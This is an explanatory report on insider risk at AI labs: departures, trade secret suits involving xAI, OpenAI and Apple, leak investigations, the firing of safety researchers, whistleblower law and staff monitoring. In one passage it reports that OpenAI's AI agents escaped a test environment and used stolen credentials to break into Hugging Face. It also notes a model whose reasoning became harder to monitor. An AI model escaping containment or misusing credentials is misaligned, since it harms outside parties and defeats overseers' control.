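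Time zone differences can give departing staff time to take files before their accounts are closed. OpenAI alleges that an employee sent confidential files to personal accounts just after midnight in Singapore on their last day. It was about 9 a.m. the previous day in California, so an office there that planned to close the account at the end of the working day would have been too late.

The IT team collects every device on its equipment list, including test hardware and security keys. Many companies wipe a returned laptop and give it to the next new employee, which destroys evidence. A company that keeps the laptop untouched for 90 days loses little more than the use of it during that time.

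The exit interview works best after the log review, when the interviewer knows of any transfers that need explaining. The interviewer reminds the departing employee what they must keep secret, asks whether any work files are on personal devices or accounts, and offers to help separate family photos from company documents. People who saved something by accident can admit it then without much embarrassment. The lab can ask where the employee is going next, but the employee may decline to answer.

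Finally, the leaver confirms in writing that they have returned or deleted the lab's material. A form that lists the accounts and devices they used is better than a general promise because it makes a false answer easier to prove. The leaver may still have kept a copy, so the team should check the logs for login attempts again a week or two later.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a departure procedure of this kind and still missed a large transfer. Li was among its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. Most of what is public about the case comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives only one side. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), and the case against him was still active in June 2026.

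| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to xAI |
|---|---|
| 23 and 25 July | Li receives about $7 million in total from two sales of xAI shares |
| 25 July | Copies files from his work laptop to personal storage |
| 28 July | Resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | Signs a certificate on his last day that he has returned everything |
| 11 August | xAI finds the transfer and sends a demand letter; Li changes the password of the account that holds the files |
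| 14 and 15 August | Admits, with his lawyer present, that he took the files and tried to hide it |
| 18 August | Authorises a search of his devices and accounts, but leaves out the new password |
| 28 August | xAI sues him |

xAI says it discovered the transfer during a routine review of logs from software "designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration". It does not give the number of files or explain why the software failed to block them. Li allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and the laptop's system logs. Enough of a record survived for xAI to find the transfer anyway.

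The review came 17 days after the copying and 10 days after Li had left. If xAI had checked his uploads on the day he resigned, it would have found the transfer, then three days old, while he was still an employee. xAI says it instead relied on the signed certificate and did not investigate further. It had a legal reason to emphasise this, because it accused Li of fraud and had to show that his false statement had misled it.

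The warning signs in the critical pathway would not have helped much either. xAI describes no grievance, debt or strange behaviour. The share sales look suspicious in hindsight, but xAI arranged them, partly because it hoped to keep him.

xAI asked the court to make Li hand over his devices, accounts and passwords, to keep him away from generative AI work at any competitor until it had confirmed the deletion of its files, and to award damages. Judge Rita Lin granted most of the urgent requests on 2 September. The terms are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which kept "proposed" in its title after she signed it. Li had three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days of examination. He also had to answer written questions within a week and testify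 under oath within ten days.

Lin softened some of xAI's terms. Li could buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. The search covered only devices and accounts that he had created or used since joining xAI. The order was temporary and did not decide whether he had stolen trade secrets.

It also left open whether he had to comply with everything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer raised the Fifth Amendment, which protects against self-incrimination. Lin gave Li a day to identify the parts he refused to obey on that ground and asked both sides for written arguments. A criminal investigation may therefore delay a company's access to a suspect's passwords.

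### The "reasonable measures" test

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law behind such suits, protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It does not cover information that others could easily find out by proper means. A company that lets anyone copy its training code may lose trade secret protection for it.

To meet the test of reasonable measures, xAI listed background checks, security training, encrypted devices, a dedicated security team and a written security policy. It also described the confidentiality agreement that every employee signs and the certificate they sign when they leave. The measures need not be perfect, so a successful theft does not by itself defeat the owner's claim. But many of xAI's measures are policies and certifications, and a defence lawyer would probably ask how often anyone checked that staff followed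 them.

Departure records can be valuable evidence that a lab treated its material as secret, if they show that it ended each leaver's access, collected each laptop and followed up odd transfers. The lab also has to identify what was secret. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, general knowledge in the field does not qualify as a trade secret even when a company keeps it confidential.

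### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. One, apparently Li, had allegedly uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another had allegedly copied files including a recording of Musk discussing future plans. Both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took the files.

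Judge Lin, who also had the case against Li, dismissed this one in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her: "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". xAI described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but alleged no facts to show that OpenAI encouraged them or used what they took. The claims about the other six employees were even weaker. One had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and xAI had not accused two of them of taking anything.

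Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because it should have done that work before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn the methods behind Grok 4's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Lin calling questions about candidates' previous work "a routine part of the hiring process". She found that xAI had not plausibly shown that Li revealed any secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again.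 South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she thought it would be "futile" for xAI to continue.

xAI could support its lawsuit against Li with its own logs and his alleged admissions. For its lawsuit against OpenAI, it also needed facts about what happened after the files reached a personal account, where its monitoring ended. xAI could have demanded OpenAI's internal records only if the case had gone far enough, but it needed some of the facts those records might contain to get to that stage.

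In many American states, a company can argue that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead them to use its secrets. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California rejects this argument because it would in effect stop people from working for competitors. She also points out that xAI's restraining order against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order, and since he never worked there, xAI had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his files. The order was still worth having, because keeping the code from a rival mattered more than a later claim for damages.

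When there is no direct evidence that stolen information was used, courts sometimes accept indirect evidence. Beck Reed Riden describes a case over self-driving cars in which a start-up demonstrated advanced capabilities ten weeks after an employee left its competitor WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction. In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed out that a rival's product had the same odd bugs as its own.

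AI labs will find such evidence harder to collect. A sudden improvement in a competitor's models is weak evidence of theft when every lab releases better models every few months, and a stolen training method leaves no recognisable text in the finished weights. Copied code is easier to trace because it may contain the same bugs as the original, but outsiders normally can't see a competitor's training code.

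### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple's dispute with OpenAI is about consumer hardware, but Apple has tried to supply the link that xAI's case lacked. In a complaint filed on 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former Apple staff had stolen. It also sued OpenAI's hardware business, io Products, and two of those former staff, the engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan.

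Most of the allegations about Liu concern failures at departure. Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* reports that Liu allegedly kept a work laptop after leaving in January, exploited an unknown login bug and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), the access lasted weeks, and Apple came across the bug while investigating internal messages. Checking the equipment list and testing the old login might have exposed the missing laptop and the bug within days.

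OpenAI disputes Apple's account and has published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help finding files after he had left, as late as 5 March. One told him to send a colleague files from his Apple-linked iCloud account, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), and another participant called the exchange "highly irregular". OpenAI also blames Apple's account management for leaving former staff with access. If the messages are complete, they give Liu an innocent reason for opening some files, but they would not explain any use of those files at OpenAI.

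On 31 August, Apple submitted what it says is evidence that a former engineer used stolen secrets at OpenAI and taught an AI agent to run them, according to MacRumors. OpenAI replied that Apple had not shown that anyone stole confidential information. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets.

Apple also complains that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if staff took documents and it is using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

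In October, Judge Edward Davila allowed Apple early access to some of OpenAI's files and quick depositions of three former Apple employees. At a hearing on 14 October, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and agreed to make forensic images of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce this agreement. Davila was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets, which he called a "huge ask".

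Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an unnamed employee had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), this person allegedly sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, some of them in the midnight transfer from Singapore. OpenAI also alleges that the employee presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence for the claims.

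| Accusation | Evidence of copying | Evidence of use by the new employer | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against Li | Logs and alleged admissions | Not needed to sue him | Active in June 2026 |
| xAI against OpenAI | Files that two employees allegedly took | None the judge found plausible | Dismissed with prejudice in June 2026 |
| Apple against OpenAI | Downloads after Liu's departure | Alleged use by a former engineer, with an AI agent | OpenAI's promise of 14 October 2026; nothing decided on theft |
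| OpenAI against Apple | More than 100 files sent to personal accounts | Alleged presentation to executives | OpenAI had asked for time to investigate |

OpenAI's accusation is at least the kind that could support a claim against Apple, because a presentation to executives would give the new employer the information. OpenAI would still have to show that the presentation contained secrets and that Apple knew, or should have known, where they came from.

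### Keeping a rival's files out

In these disputes, a lab that hired from a competitor may have to hand over employees' devices and spend months explaining how it developed a product, even if it did nothing wrong. Biermann (2026), in *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene*, expected the Apple case to draw attention to how companies bring in new staff.

Before the first interview, the lab should tell candidates in writing not to reveal confidential information. Interviewers should ask about published work or set a problem of their own. Judge Lin accepted that questions about past work are routine, but "How did your last employer train its newest model?" would be hard to defend. Recruiters should use company accounts that keep messages. Encrypted chats did not make OpenAI liable, but xAI could point to them as suspicious, and a complete record could have shown that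 nobody asked for files.

Before starting, a new employee confirms that they have returned their old employer's devices and kept no documents. Many people forget about automatic backups, so the lab should ask specifically about cloud accounts and old phones. On the first day, the lab issues a clean laptop that blocks personal storage and USB drives. The DLP software that scans outgoing files for the lab's own secrets can also scan incoming files for a competitor's name or confidentiality notice.

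If a new employee connects an AI agent to a personal account, the agent may read old work files there and save what it learns, or write code based on them. The lab can block such connections and, if a problem comes to light, check the agent's stored memory.

Data theft can also involve former colleagues, as the messages to Liu suggest. New staff should refuse even friendly requests for help with their old employer's files and report them to the lab's lawyers.

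If a competitor's document turns up, the investigator isolates the file, records who has opened it and passes it to a lawyer, who decides whether to inform the other company. Reading the file carefully would spread the secret, and deleting it would look like destroying evidence. Anyone who has studied it may have to stay off the related project for a while.

A lab can't erase what a new researcher remembers, and California allows it to hire them for their general skill and experience. Its best protection against a later accusation of theft is a dated record of its own work, such as code history, experiment logs and notes on failed attempts. If a competitor claims the lab developed something suspiciously quickly, those records can show when the work began and who did it.

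## Leak inquiries, whistleblower protection and staff privacy

When staff take files to a competitor, the company often knows who took them but not how the competitor used them. After a leak to the press, the lab can read what got out but may not know who disclosed it, because the source may have passed it on in a conversation that left no trace in the lab's logs. The source may also have been trying to warn the public of a danger, so identifying them can do harm that catching a thief does not.

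### From the article back to its readers

An investigator starts by dividing the article into separate facts, such as a codename, a launch date and a test score. They discard anything already public and search the lab's documents and messages for the rest. Mistakes are especially helpful. If the article gives a wrong launch date that appears in only one draft of a plan, the information probably came from that draft.

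The investigator uses access settings to list who could have opened each document and file logs to list who did. They look for people who appear on several of these lists and check the dates, since someone who first opened a memo the day after the leak was published is an unlikely source.

OpenAI has reportedly automated much of the work of tracing leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by the technology news site The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Security staff feed a published article into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, emails and Slack messages. The tool suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

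In a leak inquiry, a language model has an advantage over a keyword search because reporters paraphrase. It could connect "the new model hides its thinking" with a memo that uses none of those words. It also makes inquiries easier to run. If a search takes minutes instead of a week, a lab may run one after every unwelcome article, and each search may cover the messages of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the leak.

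The tool can find only what people wrote down, so its results will include an employee who discussed a secret on Slack but not one who heard it over lunch. This skews the results towards people who put more in writing, whether or not they leaked anything.

### Nine people who could read both documents

Suppose an article about the invented lab with 5,000 staff reveals two secrets. One appears only in a launch plan that 400 people could read, and the other only in a technical memo that 60 could read. Nine people could read both, so they seem the obvious suspects.

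But there would probably be some overlap even if nobody had leaked anything. The 400 people who can read the plan are 8% of the staff, so if access to the two documents were unrelated, about five of the memo's 60 readers would also be able to read the plan by chance. Senior managers and launch coordinators can read many documents, so an overlap of nine is not surprising.

The reporter may also have had more than one source. At least one of the documents was open to 451 people (400 + 60 − 9). If one of them disclosed the plan and another disclosed the memo, there are 23,991 possible pairs. The facts could also have come from an investor, a supplier or someone who overheard a meeting.

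Even if the investigator knew that one of the nine was the source, each person's chance of being the source would average 11%. If the investigator thought there was only a 50% chance that the source was among them, the average would fall below 6%. Being one of the nine is a reason to look at the logs, but it doesn't prove that the person was the source.

The logs might show that only four of the nine had opened both documents before publication. That narrows the list, but opening documents is part of their job. Better evidence would be something like a marked copy of the memo or a record of it going to a personal account.

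The investigator should also look for evidence that could clear people. If the article contains a third secret that none of the nine could have known, the theory that one of them was the only source is probably wrong. The lab can also test its search tool on an article based on an authorised briefing. If the tool lists 30 people as likely sources when none of them spoke to the reporter, being on such a list is weak evidence against anyone.

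### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers look for signs of misbehaviour in the step-by-step reasoning, or "chain of thought", that many current models write out. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

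*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security investigators called in several employees and asked three of them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

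The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

In its first statement, quoted by The Standard, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the full text in Financial Express. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that using it was not the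 only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. Khushi reported for Reuters that they denied in it being the source of the article about Astra. They asked the company to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside groups. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, treats this last request as an early test of the company's sincerity. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

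The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI each described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group, but had given no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

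Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it. They did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it to the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but did not publicly explain what was.

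### METR's part and what OpenAI has not disclosed

METR became involved after a security incident in July. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI let METR staff investigate. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, they worked in OpenAI's offices for six days with Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR.

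Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, so some communication with METR and Greenblatt was part of his job. The investigation's scope had caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Korbak says he used Signal and OpenAI's Slack to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

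Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information at issue, who received it or which rule each person broke. It also has not said whether it found the source of the Astra article. No report shows that its leak-search tool played any part. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 20 Democratic members of Congress asked the company to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

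The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have a strong case but be unable to publish it because of employment law or concern for its secrets. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule that their colleagues often broke without punishment, in which case both accounts would be partly true. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence either way. It destroys records an investigator might need, but Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and a security researcher might do it just to be careful.

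The inquiry also seems to have shifted from who told a news site about Astra to complaints about Signal, METR and an inbox. Investigators can't always ignore a different offence they find along the way. But if the original allegation remains unproved, someone should check whether the company would normally dismiss people for the new offence.

### The 2024 dismissals

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. The first reports did not establish what either had allegedly leaked.

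Aschenbrenner later gave his account in a podcast. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises it and cautions that it is only one side. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate against foreign spies and shared it with board members, for which human resources gave him a warning. The official reason for his dismissal was that he had sent a different document, on preparing for advanced AI, to outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason for firing him.

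If his account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for warning about the kind of theft its insider risk team tries to prevent. Outsiders have no good way to find out whether the account is complete. Izmailov's case is even harder to judge because he has said little about it publicly.

### Whom American law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for making certain reports and from using a contract to prevent those reports (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not an office manager who overhears a worrying conversation.

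The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the state's AI transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

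Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups, so the law would not protect a disclosure to METR. It might protect a warning to managers that a new design would make a model impossible to monitor.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report.

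The rule on evidence may matter most in a lawsuit. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A vague reference to a breach of trust would not meet this high standard. Another OpenAI case shows the difficulty without such a rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

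Federal trade secret law separately protects whistleblowers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, people can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including the secret in a court filing under seal. According to Troutman, an American law firm, Congress added the immunity to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with the threat of a trade secrets lawsuit. In *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, Grimes describes a case in which a court applied the immunity to a dismissed manager who had disclosed company secrets to her lawyer.

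Staff could easily miss that the immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to the files, protect a message to a reporter or prevent the employer from firing them. A company that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received that notice.

A protected disclosure can look like theft to an investigator. Suppose an engineer sends 30 confidential files to a law firm at midnight. The logs record a large transfer to an unknown outside address, but the immunity may cover every file. The investigator should leave the message unopened and pass the alert to an outside lawyer, who can find out whether the firm represents the engineer.

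Both laws do not cover many warnings about AI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking the law. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

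The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would fill part of the gap by covering contractors and former staff as well as employees, and by protecting reports of security lapses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a senator tried to fast-track the bill in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

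### Whom EU law protects

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the fields it lists. These fields have included the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous tool for reporting breaches of the Act.

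Under the EU's whistleblower directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but staff may go straight to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A report that meets the directive's conditions does not count as unlawful disclosure of a trade secret. If the employer later takes action that harms the whistleblower, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the report.

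| Law | People protected | Subject of the report | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the gravest AI risks | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
| US trade secret immunity | Anyone, including contractors, but only against trade secret claims | Suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence, or a court under seal |
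| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breach of EU law in a listed field | Internal channels, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

Most of the leading labs' researchers work in California, so the directive will help few of them. It matters more for offices in cities such as Dublin and Paris. A company that investigates staff in several countries needs to know which law protects each person before questioning them about a leak.

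### How far a lab may monitor its staff

California lets employers monitor company devices and accounts fairly freely if they tell staff. The state constitution's right to privacy applies to private companies, but a clear monitoring policy weakens an employee's claim. In 2002 a state appeals court held that an employee who had signed such a policy could not expect privacy even on a company computer he kept at home.

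Personal devices have more protection. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking for access to personal social media, which it defines to include text messages and email. An exception lets them request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, as long as they use it only for that purpose. A request to see the chats with one named person fits this exception much better than a request to search a whole phone. State law also generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, so an investigator can't secretly record an interview.

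The California Consumer Privacy Act gives employees of larger companies the right to know what personal data their employer collects and why. The employer may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. From January 2027, companies must also notify staff before using software to largely replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter limits. An employer can seldom rely on an employee's consent to monitoring, because an employee can't easily refuse. Instead, it usually has to show a legitimate interest in the monitoring that outweighs the harm to staff. It must collect no more data than it needs, tell staff in advance what kinds of monitoring it does, and assess the risks of any large-scale system. It generally can't leave a decision to dismiss someone entirely to an algorithm.

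Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show roughly how far employers may go in monitoring staff. In 2017 the court ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages to his brother and fiancée. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him that it might read the contents, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In 2019 the court accepted hidden cameras over the tills of a Spanish supermarket, because the manager had found large losses and filmed for only ten days.

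By that standard, a short search of one suspect's work messages after a serious leak is easier to defend than a tool that scans everyone's messages whenever an article appears. In Germany, a company whose staff have elected a works council also needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor behaviour.

Labs should also be careful about keeping notes on employees' private lives. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million for keeping records of staff's illnesses, family problems and beliefs. A lab would take a similar risk if it kept files on all its employees' debts and divorces to try to spot future thieves.

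### Whether monitoring deters safety warnings

Employees can often see a danger before anyone else. According to the congressional letter that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. An employee who expects such a warning to lead to an inquiry may decide not to give it.

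Korbak says former colleagues told the three dismissed researchers that they had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The three have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey or a count of reports before and after the dismissals. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff saw three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and did not learn what conduct could get them dismissed too.

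The usual reply to this objection is to offer separate reporting channels. OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but it evidently did not satisfy the staff who signed that month's open letter. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its whistleblower policy, after similar steps by Anthropic, although both companies had lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections.

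A lab's systems can identify employees who use an anonymous hotline. If an employee writes a report on a company laptop, monitoring software may record the web address, the text and the time. A leak-search tool could also analyse an anonymous complaint as easily as an article. If the complaint mentioned both the launch plan and the technical memo, the tool would return the same nine names. The lab should run the hotline through an outside provider, exclude it from monitoring and forbid investigators from trying to identify its users.

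Even a good hotline wouldn't have resolved the dispute about METR, because the researchers wanted to speak to outside experts as part of their work. Clear rules about what staff can share would help more. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October 2026, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can tell from such a list what to withhold, even if they disagree with it.

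Another response is to have someone outside the investigation approve its most intrusive steps. Before investigators ask for a personal phone, for example, a reviewer could check the allegation, limit the search to relevant chats, and ask whether the person has recently reported a safety problem. The reviewer would not share that last answer with the investigators.

A review could prevent some unfair inquiries, but only if the reviewer can refuse permission and does not answer to an executive whom the leak embarrassed. A company lawyer is a poor choice because their duty is to the company. A director or an outside retired judge would be more convincing. The review would not reassure staff who never heard about it, so the lab should publish how it works and, after a disputed dismissal, whether the reviewer agreed, which OpenAI could do without revealing secrets.

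### Suspicion by nationality

The best-known defendants in this field include Linwei Ding, who was born in China, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who denies the charge against him. Cases like these can lead colleagues to suspect anyone from the same countries. In February 2022, the US Department of Justice ended its "China Initiative", a programme against economic espionage that had run for a little over three years. The department acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese origin.

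Labs can also be too quick to dismiss concerns about foreign spying. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's human resources staff called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Foreign governments recruit employees, and some put pressure on employees' relatives in their home countries. Labs need to be able to discuss this risk without treating every employee from a particular country as a suspect.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is stealing data. Suppose 500 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff come from one country and include two of the year's three data thieves, an assumption deliberately unfavourable to them. The other 498 have still taken nothing, and a lab that watched only this group would miss the third thief.

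Unequal scrutiny can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. If investigators search two years of records for staff from one country but 90 days for everyone else, they will look at about eight times as much activity per person. They will find more old transfers in the first group even if everyone behaves the same.

Federal and California law forbid employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. Export rules complicate this, since a company may need a licence before it shows certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen. An employee's citizenship can therefore affect whether they may open a file, but the export rules don't give investigators a reason to suspect that employee if the file goes missing.

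Labs can reduce nationality bias in investigations by opening cases only in response to conduct, such as an unexplained upload, and by reviewing the same length of history for everyone who does the same thing. This addresses direct bias, but some indirect bias remains because some conduct is closely linked to nationality.

A rule might flag anyone who logs in from a listed country. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 500 of whom come from such a country. If 10% of those 500 log in from there while visiting family, the rule will flag 50 of them. If 0.5% of the other 4,500 log in from there, it will flag about 22. A member of the smaller group is then 20 times as likely to be flagged for an innocent trip. The lab could require an unusual transfer as well as the login before flagging anyone, and compare how often its rules flag innocent people in each group. Someone outside the investigation team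 should make that comparison, so that investigators don't need a list of everyone's nationality.

Rules that trigger an investigation based on what staff do, such as sharing files or contacting outsiders, do little to protect people who raise safety concerns. Talking to an outside researcher or sending a file to a lawyer can also trigger an investigation. Even if a lab applies such a rule equally to everyone, it could still make its safety team afraid to speak up.

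### Keeping a record of investigators' searches

Investigators can also misuse their access. In December 2022, TikTok's owner ByteDance admitted that employees trying to find the source of leaks had improperly obtained the data of two journalists who used the app. The employees had hoped to learn whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. The attempt failed, and the company dismissed four employees.

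A lab can make this harder by recording every search, with the investigator's name, the person searched, the case number, the reason and the time. Someone outside the team can then read a sample each month and follow up any search without an open case. A tool like OpenAI's needs a fuller record that includes the prompt, the results and whose messages the software read, because a single prompt can search the whole company. The Decoder does not report whether OpenAI keeps such a record.

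Records of investigators' searches partly address both objections. They can show that investigators looked up staff from one country more often than other staff for similar conduct. They can also help an employee who claims retaliation. If investigators began searching the employee's messages two days after he or she made a safety complaint, and no alert or article prompted the search, the company would struggle to prove under SB 53 that the complaint made no difference.

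The records are much less useful against an executive who opens a case through the proper process for a bad reason, because every search would then have a case number and an approval. Only a reviewer who could question the reason for the case, and stop it, would have a chance of catching the abuse.
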